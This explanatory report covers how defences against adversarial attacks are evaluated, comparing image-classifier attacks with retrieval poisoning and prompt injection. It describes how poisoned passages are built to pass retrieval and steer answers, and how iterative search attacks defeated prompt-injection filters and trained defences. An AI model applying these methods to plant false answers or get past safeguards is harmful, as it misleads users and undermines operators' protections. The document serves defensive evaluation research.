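# Testing defences against attacks adapted to them, in image classification and retrieval poisoning

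## Attacks on image classifiers and on retrieval systems, and how defences are tested

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output by controlling part of its input. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "panda" to a picture. The attacker alters the picture, usually too slightly for a person to notice. A newer target is language models that answer questions using a collection of documents, to which the attacker adds their own. Researchers have developed many defences against both kinds of attack. These defences change how a model learns, clean up its input or filter its documents. Researchers test a defence by attacking it and counting the successes. That count depends on the attack as well as the defence, and an attack that predates the defence often succeeds far less than one built to break it.

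### Adversarial examples

A classifier f assigns the label f(x) to an image x, whose correct label is y. An adversarial example is an altered image x′ that is close to x but that the classifier gets wrong. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label (f(x′) ≠ y), from a targeted one, which succeeds only with a wrong label t that the attacker picked beforehand (f(x′) = t). In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda changes the classifier's output to "gibbon", though a person sees no difference.

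A common way to define how close an altered image x′ must be to the original x is to cap the change to any single pixel value at a limit ε (epsilon), written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. In an ordinary 8-bit image, every value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. A limit of ε = 8/255 then lets the attacker change every pixel value at once by up to 8 steps each, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128, but a value of 250 can rise only to 255 because the altered image must stay inside the valid range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The limit stands in for human judgement about whether the picture still shows the same thing. A picture of a panda changed this little still shows a panda, so any other label is an error.

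An attacker cannot try every image within the limit, so they use a loss function L(x′, y) to guide the search. The loss is high when the classifier's output is far from the correct label, and the attacker changes the image to raise it while staying within ε. The usual starting point is cross-entropy, which ordinary training minimises. The gradient of the loss gives the direction, brighter or darker, in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method from the panda paper moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction in one step, while later methods take many small steps. Tramèr and colleagues regard the choice of loss function as the key part of any attack built for a particular defence.

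Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack on each one. It depends on the classifier, the limit and the attack together. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an early measurement by Kurakin and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The one-step method produced error rates of about 63–69% for limits from 2 to 32 pixel steps, so robust accuracy was roughly 31–37%. Raising the limit sixteenfold hardly changed the result, which suggests that a single step makes poor use of a larger limit. A better attack might also succeed on images where this one failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

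### How a retrieval system answers a question

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means that a language model answers a question from passages fetched out of a document collection. The people who build such systems want answers that are more current, and less often invented, than those the model gives from its training alone. A question goes through these stages:

1. The collection holds the passages. For Natural Questions (NQ), a question set that many of the experiments use, it contains 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia.
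2. The retriever converts the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and scores each passage by how similar its vector is to the question's.
3. The K highest-scoring passages go forward. K is the retrieval depth, and experiments often set it to 5.
4. An optional defence may drop, reorder or group these passages, or have the model answer from separate groups and then combine the answers.
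5. The answering model receives the question together with whatever passages remain, and writes the answer.

In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the answer to a question q as F(q, R_K(q, C ∪ P)), where C is the clean collection, P is the attacker's passages, R_K is the retriever at depth K, and F is the defence and answering model together. The attacker controls only P.

### Retrieval poisoning and the two conditions of PoisonedRAG

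Retrieval poisoning means inserting passages into the collection so that the system gives an answer the attacker chose. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version that later papers use as a baseline. The attacker picks a target question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook. They get a few passages into the collection by editing Wikipedia pages, hosting a website that the collection draws on, or using write access as an insider. They cannot read the rest of the collection or query the answering model.

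Each poisoned passage must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the retriever ranks the passage among the top K for the target question, since a passage that is not retrieved cannot affect the answer. The generation condition is that the answering model gives the target answer when that passage is its only context. These conditions can conflict. For example, a passage that merely repeats the question ranks very high but contains no false claim to lead the model to the target answer.

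Zou and colleagues' comparison attacks on NQ show what happens when one condition fails. Passages that only repeated the question filled all five retrieved slots but succeeded 3% of the time. Text optimised only to force the model's output never reached the top five and succeeded 2% of the time. The false claim alone, without text to help retrieval, took about half the slots and succeeded for 69% of questions. PoisonedRAG, which combines one piece of text for each condition, succeeded for 97%. The text added for retrieval is not always necessary. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the false claim alone succeeded every time.

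The paper's headline result of 97% came from adding five poisoned passages per question to the 2.7 million clean ones, with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model. The same attack reached 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, a set built from web search. Each figure is based on 100 short factual questions, and without any attack the system answered only 70% of the NQ questions correctly. The set-up also favoured the attacker, because K was 5 as well and the poisoned passages could therefore fill the whole context. When Zou and colleagues raised K to 50 on HotpotQA, success fell to 41%, which is still high for an attacker who supplies a tenth of the context.

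The 97% success rate is best read as a result for one system in 2024, because later retests gave lower rates. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the attack on NQ with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model and measured 62%. They attribute the difference to the change of model, which they made because Google had withdrawn PaLM 2. They also used their own set of questions, which may explain part of the difference. After they added to the collection many more passages containing the correct answers, the success rate fell to 3%.

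### Terms for describing an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches their goal. Zou and colleagues count a success whenever the target answer appears in the system's reply, while Chen and colleagues also require that the correct answer be absent. The poison budget B is the number of passages the attacker may insert for each question. PoisonedRAG normally uses B = 5, while *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows only B = 1. B and K are set separately but must be considered together, because an attacker with B at least as large as K can replace every clean passage among the K retrieved passages.

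White-box access means that the attacker has a component's parameters and gradients, while black-box access means having only its outputs, or less. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) noted that papers used these terms inconsistently, and their meanings also differ between the two settings here. For an image classifier, white-box access usually covers the entire model. In PoisonedRAG it covers only the retriever, and the black-box attacker cannot even query the retriever. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on NQ with either kind of access, and on HotpotQA it succeeded 94% of the time with white-box access and 99% with black-box access. The narrow meaning of white-box access helps explain why it gave so little advantage, since it could help only with retrieval and the black-box passages already reached the top five nearly every time.

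A fixed attack, which may be a stored set of attack inputs, is not changed in response to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised with knowledge of that defence. An attack is not adaptive just because the attacker has access to part of the system. For example, an attacker can have the retriever's gradients but know nothing about the filter behind it. Adapting to that filter does not require gradients either, since an attacker can write passages with the filter in mind.

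A "fixed" attack can also mean two different things. In image work, researchers usually rerun an existing attack program on the defended classifier, which generates new altered images using the same method. In retrieval work, they often reuse the passages themselves. Chen and colleagues inserted each attack's passages into the collection once, then tested eight defences on that unchanged collection.

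### The usual test of a defence

Researchers test defences in much the same way in both fields. They pick some known attacks, run them on the system with and without the defence, and report how much less often the attacks succeed.

*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) trains an image classifier alongside a second network that learns to attack it. The paper tests the classifier against a many-step gradient attack at several strengths, the Carlini–Wagner attack (which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier), adversarial examples carried over from another model, random search, and the second network itself. It reports accuracy on unaltered images and under each attack, alongside the figures for other classifiers. The attacks are varied by the standards of the time. However, the paper labels the Carlini–Wagner attack "adaptive", while this report would call it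 fixed, because it dates from 2016 and nobody had reworked it for this defence. Only the second network could be called adaptive, and the defence had already trained against it. Today much of this testing is automatic. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, scores classifiers with a standard package of attacks called AutoAttack.

Zou and colleagues tested a defence that rewords the user's question before retrieval, since poisoned passages match the original wording and may rank lower for a new one. They kept their existing passages, had GPT-4 produce five rewordings of each target question, and ran the system again. On NQ, the poisoned share of the retrieved passages fell from 96% to 83%, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97% to 87%. They reasonably concluded that rewording does not protect the system. However, the ten-point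 drop in ASR was measured against an attack that was not adapted to the defence, because the passages were written for the original questions. An attacker who expected rewording could prepare for several phrasings. The drop may also be particular to the set-up, since Zhang and colleagues tested a paraphrasing defence against PoisonedRAG and measured an ASR of 62% both with and without it.

TrustRAG is a defence that groups the retrieved passages by similarity, filters out suspicious clusters and has the model assess what is left. In Chen and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded for 89–91% of questions without a defence and for 2–3% with TrustRAG. PoisonedRAG writes several passages to the same brief, so they resemble one another, and TrustRAG filters on that resemblance. The drop therefore shows only that TrustRAG works against PoisonedRAG. Chen and colleagues' own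 attack, which spreads its passages across different styles, got past TrustRAG considerably more often.

### What the two settings share, and where they differ

In both settings, the attacker can study a deployed defence before choosing inputs. Accidental noise does not adapt in this way. Camera blur, for example, does not change when someone installs a filter against it. Zou and colleagues appeal here to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its algorithm secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the same idea to the threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

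Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can change thousands of them slightly by following the gradient. But words are discrete, so attackers on text swap them one at a time or have a language model write and rewrite the passage. In PoisonedRAG, gradient-guided word swaps took about 26 seconds per passage and brought little benefit, as the figures above show. However, attacks on text need less precision, since a plainly written false statement can be enough.

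A classifier is also a single function, and an attacker with full access can often compute gradients from its output back to the pixels. A RAG system is a pipeline, and a step such as "keep the best five" passes no useful gradient back. The retriever, the filter and the answering model can each stop an attack, so an ASR of 2% does not show which of them did. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many poisoned passages reached the top K and, in some experiments, how many survived the filter.

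In image classification, ε limits how far the attacker may move each input, which keeps the correct label fixed. In retrieval poisoning, B limits how many passages the attacker may add but not their content, so two attacks with B = 5 can differ greatly in how conspicuous they are. B can also mislead about scale, because five passages are fewer than two in a million of the NQ collection but can be all five passages in the model's context.

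An image attacker alters the input that the classifier receives, whereas a poisoner leaves the user's question alone and plants text in advance in a store that all users share. The poisoned text can have little effect on other questions. When Zou and colleagues checked 1,000 of these, the black-box passages affected retrieval for 0.3% and changed none of the answers. Complaints about wrong answers to other questions are therefore less likely to reveal the attack.

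*Position* (2025), a paper on the state of research into attacks on language models, argues that these attacks are less clearly defined than small changes to images, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Targeted poisoning with short factual questions is mostly well defined, because the question, the target answer and the budget are fixed before the test begins. It is still harder to evaluate than an image attack, which has to get past only one model and stay within a limit that anyone can check. A poisoning attack can fail at any of several stages, for reasons that may have little to do with the defence.

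## Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

A defence usually looks stronger against a fixed set of attacks than against an attacker who has studied it. Researchers have measured the difference repeatedly since 2017, first for image classifiers and later for language models.

### The worst case and the tested cases

Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and let ASR(a, D) be the success rate of attack a against defence D. An attacker who can choose freely will use the best attack in A, so the danger to a system with defence D is

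max ASR(a, D) over all a in A.

The tester has only a smaller set T of attacks taken from A, and the highest rate they can report is

max ASR(a, D) over all a in T.

Every attack in T is also in A, so the maximum over T can equal the maximum over A but never exceed it. Adding attacks to T raises its maximum or leaves it unchanged. Many papers report the average over T, which is usually lower than the maximum.

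The inequality assumes that the measured rates are exact and that the attacks obey the threat model. In a small sample, a measured rate can exceed the true rate by chance, and an attack that changes pixels by more than ε can succeed where an attacker who stays within that limit would fail.

Testing with only the best single attack can still understate the danger, because the attacker may use a different attack on each case. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30 images out of 100, with no image in common. Each has an ASR of 30%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60 images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends running many attacks and counting the attacker's best result for each image.

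Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the same argument in terms of loss. The true adversarial risk L is the average, over images, of the highest loss that any change within ε can cause. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so papers report L̂(f), the average loss that one attack f causes. Uesato and colleagues call the difference, L − L̂(f), the model's obscurity to f. A low L̂(f) may therefore mean that the model has few adversarial examples, or that it has many that f fails to find.

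Attacking a published defence with a stronger search gives an estimate of its obscurity, meaning how far the original attacks overstated its accuracy. PixelDefend, which shifts each image towards the look of natural images before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) under the original attacks. Under the stronger search it kept less than 10%, so its obscurity was over 65 percentage points. A denoising defence on ImageNet fell from 75% to 0%. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples generated during training, stayed close to its original 47%. These estimates are lower bounds, since a better search might reduce accuracy further.

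### An invented example

The example below uses two imaginary defences for a retrieval system, and all its rates are made up. "Filter" detects wording that known poisoned passages share. "Voting" has the model answer once from each of several separate groups of passages, then takes the most common answer.

| Defence | Stored attack 1 | Stored attack 2 | Attack built for the defence | Highest in fixed test | Highest of all three |
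|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2% | 4% | 90% | 4% | 90% |
| Voting | 20% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 30% |

In a fixed test with the two stored attacks, Filter looks about six times as good as Voting. But an attacker who faces Filter has no reason to use either stored attack, and succeeds 90% of the time by rewording the passages. Voting is the better choice against that attacker, even though it did worse than Filter against both stored attacks.

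Averaging does not fix this. Over all three attacks Filter averages 32% and Voting 25%, which happens to be the right order. If the tester adds three more stored attacks, each with a success rate of 3% against Filter and 22% against Voting, the averages become 17.5% and 23.5% and the order flips again. The defences are the same, but attacks that nobody would choose now count for more of the average, and the attack that matters counts for less. Voting's 30% is also provisional, because somebody may yet build an attack that beats it 95% of the time.

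### Why ordinary generalisation gives no help

If a classifier mislabels 1% of 10,000 held-out photographs, it will mislabel about 1% of the next 10,000 from the same source, because the new photographs aren't chosen with its mistakes in mind. An attacker looks for inputs that the classifier mislabels and sends only those, so a classifier with a 1% error rate on random inputs can still have a 100% error rate on the attacker's inputs.

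Testing a stored attack on more cases does not correct the overstatement either. If the attack succeeds on 3% of 420 cases, the standard error of that figure is about 0.8 percentage points. With 42,000 cases it would be less than 0.1, but the tester would still not know how often a different attack would succeed. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of future loss, while L̂(f) is biased downwards from the true risk, and testing more images does not remove that bias.

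Partial success is also less useful in a defence than in other software. A translation program that handles most sentences is still helpful, but an attacker can evade a filter that recognises most phrasings of an attack by using one of the others. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which retests defences for language models, makes this point about filters and about models trained on known attacks. Real attacks will differ from the training examples because attackers have a motive to make them differ.

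An attack built after the defence is finished is the nearest equivalent to a held-out test set. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes this comparison and adds that a later change to the defence calls for a new attack that accounts for the change.

### Three causes of a large gap

The inequality alone would allow a gap of one or two points, but in practice the gap is often much larger. Tuning, quirks and age account for much of it.

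Developers often tune a defence on the same attacks they later use to test it. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) uses previously generated attacks to search for protective text to add to a language model's prompt. Nasr and colleagues got past it 96% and 98% of the time with two attack methods. Thermometer encoding, an image defence that turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, was also tested on a familiar attack. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy against the attack they had trained on. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reproduced the 80%, then brought it down to 30% with a different attack, below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding.

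A defence may also rely on quirks of the tested attacks that an attacker can easily remove. TrustRAG, for example, relies on PoisonedRAG's passages resembling one another. This reliance is harder to detect than tuning, because known attacks may share the same quirks. If a tester holds back one family of attacks during development, the defence might stop that family too, simply because it has the same quirk.

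Stored attacks also become outdated, because they were written for particular models and later models may resist them without any defence. Nasr and colleagues found that a stored attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, whereas a fresh search succeeded in 75% of cases. In a test built on that stored attack, even a defence that did nothing would score a perfect 0% attack success rate. Running the stored attacks on the undefended system shows whether a test has this problem.

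### Retested defences for image classifiers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from seven papers. A detector is meant to recognise and reject adversarial examples, not label them correctly. They tested attackers with three levels of knowledge: unaware of the detector, aware of its type and training but not its parameters, and fully informed, including its parameters. Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than believed even against the unaware attacker. Against attacks tailored to them, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

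One of the ten detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, shows how little an attack may need to be adapted. It is the classifier retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner trained it on examples from their own strong attack, and it caught 98.5% of new ones generated on the original, undefended classifier of handwritten digits. This detector and a similar one even recognised targeted attacks after training only on untargeted ones, which looks like good generalisation. But when Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack program directly on the retrained classifier, the attack succeeded every time.

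When there is no limit on how much an attack may change the image, a 100% success rate means little by itself, and the size of the change needed matters more. The detector raised the average change needed from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%, so it made the attacker's task only slightly harder. The detector's 98.5% figure came from testing it on images made for a different classifier.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted by the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2018. Their papers all claimed robustness against an attacker with full access, but none proved it. Seven of the defences relied on a form of gradient masking that makes gradients useless to the attacker. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially, within the limits set in each defence's paper.

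| Defence | Robust accuracy in the original paper | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding alone (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |

The partially broken defence was Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. The attack succeeded 45% of the time on handwritten digits. The two defences outside the group of seven both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not reduce their accuracy below what their papers had claimed. One kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% with half the limit on pixel changes. Their papers had made modest claims after testing against strong attacks, so an adaptive attack does not always show that a defence is weaker than claimed.

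Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time using different attacks. They too cut accuracy below 10% for PixelDefend, and below 1% for random resizing and padding. Because the two teams used different methods, a mistake in one attack is unlikely to explain either result. A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* stated that other researchers soon refute most papers proposing defences.

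Developers could address this by testing their own defences against attacks adapted to them. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences. Almost all had passed adaptive tests by their developers, but Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen, leaving most no more robust than a baseline model.

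A common mistake was to take an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence and run it against a new one without redesigning the attack, which made it a fixed attack. Tramèr and colleagues needed only existing techniques, which they tailored more carefully to each defence.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, but this does not give a failure rate for defences in general. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, and where they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They also do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. Their result does show that passing the developer's own adaptive test is weak evidence that a defence is robust. All but one of the teams that developed the defences replied, and those that did acknowledged that the attacks worked.

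### Retested defences for language models

Research on language models largely went back to fixed tests. In a paper published at the computer-security conference USENIX Security in 2026, Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model produce something its developer forbids, and the others to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read. Prompt injection resembles retrieval poisoning, except that the planted text contains instructions instead of false claims. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Human testers in a competition also beat every defence they were given.

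Eight of the twelve defences faced the same automated search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model reads planted instructions while carrying out simulated office tasks. In the search, another language model proposed planted text, observed how the defended system reacted and revised the text, making up to 800 attempts per case. The table compares this search with one of the benchmark's stored attacks, for seven of the defences and two underlying models.

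| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: stored | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: stored | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
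| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON look perfect against the stored attack, but the search beats them in 71% and 89% of cases, respectively. On GPT-5 Mini, testing with the stored attack shows no difference between the defences, or between any of them and no defence.

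The most striking difference is for the eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to ignore planted instructions. They reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's stored attacks, while Nasr and colleagues' search reached 96%. But these figures come from different testers as well as different attacks, and the search is much stronger even against an undefended model. Comparing MetaSecAlign with ordinary Llama under each attack is a fairer way to measure the effect of the training. With the stored attack, Nasr and colleagues measured 35% for ordinary Llama and 5% for MetaSecAlign, so the training seemed to remove six out of seven successes. With the search, they measured 100% and 96%. The training did raise the number of attempts in a typical successful search from 14 to 37, but that is still not many.

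Tests of MELON suggest that most of the rise in attack success comes from searching rather than from knowing the defence. On ordinary Llama, the stored attack beat MELON 23% of the time. A search without any description of MELON reached 76%, and a search with full knowledge of it reached 95%. An outsider can search by trying attacks, watching the results and revising, without reading the paper.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank the twelve defences. They followed each defence's original test, so what counts as success varies. Against StruQ, a defence that trains the model to keep instructions and data apart, the attacker only had to make the model output a set phrase, and did so in every case. Against Data Sentinel, which hides a secret in a trial task and checks whether the model still repeats it, the reported figure is the attacker's accuracy (over 80%) at making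 the model do a different task, rather than an ASR. Small differences within the table above also mean little, because there were only 80 cases and the search, whose results vary between runs, was run only once on each. The stored column uses just one attack template, and a broader fixed test would probably have narrowed the gap somewhat.

Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2017, 2018 and 2020 retests and *The Attacker Moves Second*. Independent results therefore carry extra weight, and one from June 2026 supports the general finding less cleanly than its headline result suggests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each defence's highest ASR under stored attacks with its highest under six adaptive attacks. On Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B,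 the average over defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B it rose by 11.5 percentage points, so the average gap across the two models was 15.8 points.

That comparison ran the stored attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks, which need far more resources, on only 40. He et al. picked the 40 because a simple stored attack had already succeeded on each of them when the model had no defence. On the full 420, even the strongest stored attack used for testing beat the undefended model less than half the time. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases.

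There is also a bias in the other direction. At least one stored attack had beaten the undefended Qwen model on each of the 40 cases, but an adaptive search modelled on Nasr and colleagues' succeeded on only 57.5% of them. The adaptive attacks were therefore weaker than trying the simple stored ones in turn, at least where there was no defence. A stronger search would have raised the adaptive figures. It is hard to know which bias is larger, so the 15.8-point difference suggests that a gap exists but doesn't reliably measure its size. He and colleagues also have an interest in showing that older defences fail, because they propose their own, which does best in their tests.

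Their results include a real case like the invented example above. On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard averaged 3.3% and Prompt Sandwiching 17.1% under stored attacks, but under adaptive attacks PIGuard averaged 33.8% and Prompt Sandwiching 16.3%. The order also reversed on Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison is more reliable than the overall gap, since both defences faced the same 40 cases. However, in Nasr and colleagues' search, PIGuard was the stronger of the two on both models in the table above. Neither ranking is final. He and colleagues averaged over six attacks instead of taking the worst, and the two studies used different models.

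Nearly all of these defences try to make the model ignore hostile text or recognise it before it does harm. Another group restricts what the system can do. Progent, for example, checks every action against a set of rules and blocks any that break them, however persuasive the planted text was. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that the evidence for such defences also comes mostly from fixed tests. But they found no result showing that these defences fail in the same way, and there is some reason to expect that they don't, because rewording an instruction does not change which actions the rules permit. Nasr and colleagues left out a related group, which plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because their attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen cases.

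Narisetty and colleagues, at a security company, ran a small test of Progent. Stored attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without it and 4.2% with it, while an attack they wrote by hand to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the stored ones, and the number to report is still the higher one, 4.2%. The test used a single weak model and one attack template, so it doesn't settle whether Progent withstands adaptive attacks. Rules about actions would in any case do little against ordinary retrieval poisoning, where the harm is a false answer and the system takes no forbidden action.

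### What fixed tests are good for

A fixed test can show that a defence fails. The highest ASR over the tested attacks is a lower bound on the worst case, so if a stored attack within the threat model succeeds 60% of the time, the worst-case ASR is at least 60%. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner began with an attacker unaware of the detector, and that test exposed problems in six of the ten detectors. Testers can sensibly run the low-effort attacks first and build an adaptive one only for a defence that survives them.

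Stored attacks are also useful as regression checks, which are tests that developers repeat after each change to see whether it broke something. Suppose a team replaces its retriever and the success rate of a stored set of poisoned passages rises from 3% to 40%. The team has learned, for very little money, that the new version is more vulnerable to those passages. If the rate stays at 3%, the new version still stops those passages but may not stop others. The team should also run the same passages without the defence from time to time, because passages that no longer work on the undefended system cannot be used to detect a broken defence.

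Some attackers only copy existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attacks, even though a determined attacker gets past them. A fixed test can estimate protection against copied attacks reasonably well if the attacks it uses resemble those in circulation. A developer can fairly claim that a defence stops known attacks, provided the claim names those attacks and is limited to them.

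## Stating what the defence claims and what the attacker may know and do

A developer can list the known attacks that a defence stops, but to claim that it also stops attacks nobody has built yet, the developer has to describe what the attacker may know and do. The description must be exact enough for someone else to build an attack that fits it and, if the attack works, to show that the claim is false. Writing this claim is the first task in an adaptive test.

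### A claim that an attack could refute

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that claims without a threat model are often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, a developer might claim only that a filter "makes the classifier robust". If someone defeats the filter, the developer can always reply that the attacker changed the image too much or knew too much. Taken literally, though, the claim is false, because an attacker with no limits could replace every picture with solid grey.

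A refutable claim contains a number, a set of test cases and a threat model. One example is "at least 45% of the CIFAR-10 test images are still classified correctly under any change within 8/255, even if the attacker has the model's weights". An attack that meets these conditions and cuts accuracy to 30% refutes the claim.

People who attack a defence must also stay within its threat model if they want to refute its claim. Suppose the developer claims robustness to changes whose Euclidean length (the L2 norm) is at most 1.5. An attack that moves every pixel value by 0.1 does not refute this, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the length of the change is therefore 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. The attack is still worth publishing because it shows how narrow the protection is.

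How strong an attacker to assume depends on the purpose of the test. A developer protecting one spam filter from spammers who have no access to the model can assume an attacker with the same limits. Someone studying the worst case for a self-driving car's vision system should assume a stronger attacker, even if nobody wants to attack the car, because a deliberate search can find faults that are too rare for random testing to catch. If a fault occurs once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

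### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

A threat model has four parts. The goal defines what counts as success. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows before starting, access covers what they can inspect, query or alter, and the budget limits how much they can change or spend.

| Part | Image classifier | Retrieval system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label, or one chosen label | A chosen false answer to a chosen question |
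| Knowledge | The defence's design, including how it makes random choices | The defence's design, the question's wording, the correct answer, the contents of the collection |
| Access | Weights and gradients, scores for each label, or the final label only | Write access to the collection; parameters or outputs of the retriever, the answering model and the defence |
| Budget | The norm and ε, number of queries, computation | B (stated together with K), passage length, number of queries, computation |

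For images, the choice of norm and ε needs justification. Real attackers rarely limit themselves to tiny pixel changes, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* acknowledges, but a classifier that fails within such a limit will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. Some applications also need a narrower goal. For example, a malware detector's developer may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not harmless programs flagged as malicious.

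If an image defence makes random choices, such as resizing each picture by a random amount, the threat model must state what the attacker knows about those choices. The attacker might know only the range of sizes, or also the size the defence will pick for their image. An attack that works for most sizes is harder to build than one that works for a single known size.

The most basic assumption in retrieval poisoning is that the attacker can write to the document collection. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker can add one document per question but cannot alter or delete existing ones, and the paper does not settle whether any particular deployment would allow this. Zhang and colleagues also rule out changing the user's question, which they would count as a jailbreak.

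The attacker usually knows the target question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and in Chen and colleagues' work, the attacker also knows the correct answer. Chen and colleagues use that answer to write one passage that casts doubt on the evidence for it.

"Black-box" can describe different kinds of access to the answering model. PoisonedRAG's attacker cannot query the model, while the attacker in *InceptionRAG* (2026) can query it through its public interface. The InceptionRAG attacker can therefore test passages on the model, but would need to see the output of the complete defended system to learn how a filter treats them. A threat model should state separately whether the attacker can query the model and whether they can query the defended system.

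The budget can also take different forms. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) limit the attacker to a fraction of the K retrieved passages, usually one in ten. They call this fraction ε, but it is unrelated to the pixel limit. They also assume that the clean passages agree on the correct answer and that at least two of them support it. Conditions like these belong in the claim, because the defence may fail on questions that only one clean passage answers.

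### Why language models make goals harder to define

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label and the change to the image stays within the limit ε, and a short program can check both. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that research on language models no longer defines attacks this clearly. The goal is often to make the model produce something "harmful", which is a matter of judgement. Researchers also tend to allow any input, so asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied could count as an attack, although it reveals no new weakness.

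Some threat models let the attacker retrain the model. Studying this for an image classifier would be pointless, because anyone who can retrain the classifier can make it inaccurate. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding work on narrower, formally defined problems, as image researchers did with ε. They also report the opposing view that preventing jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than classifying images, because a forbidden output is wrong in every context, whereas a classifier must still be able to give any label when that label is correct.

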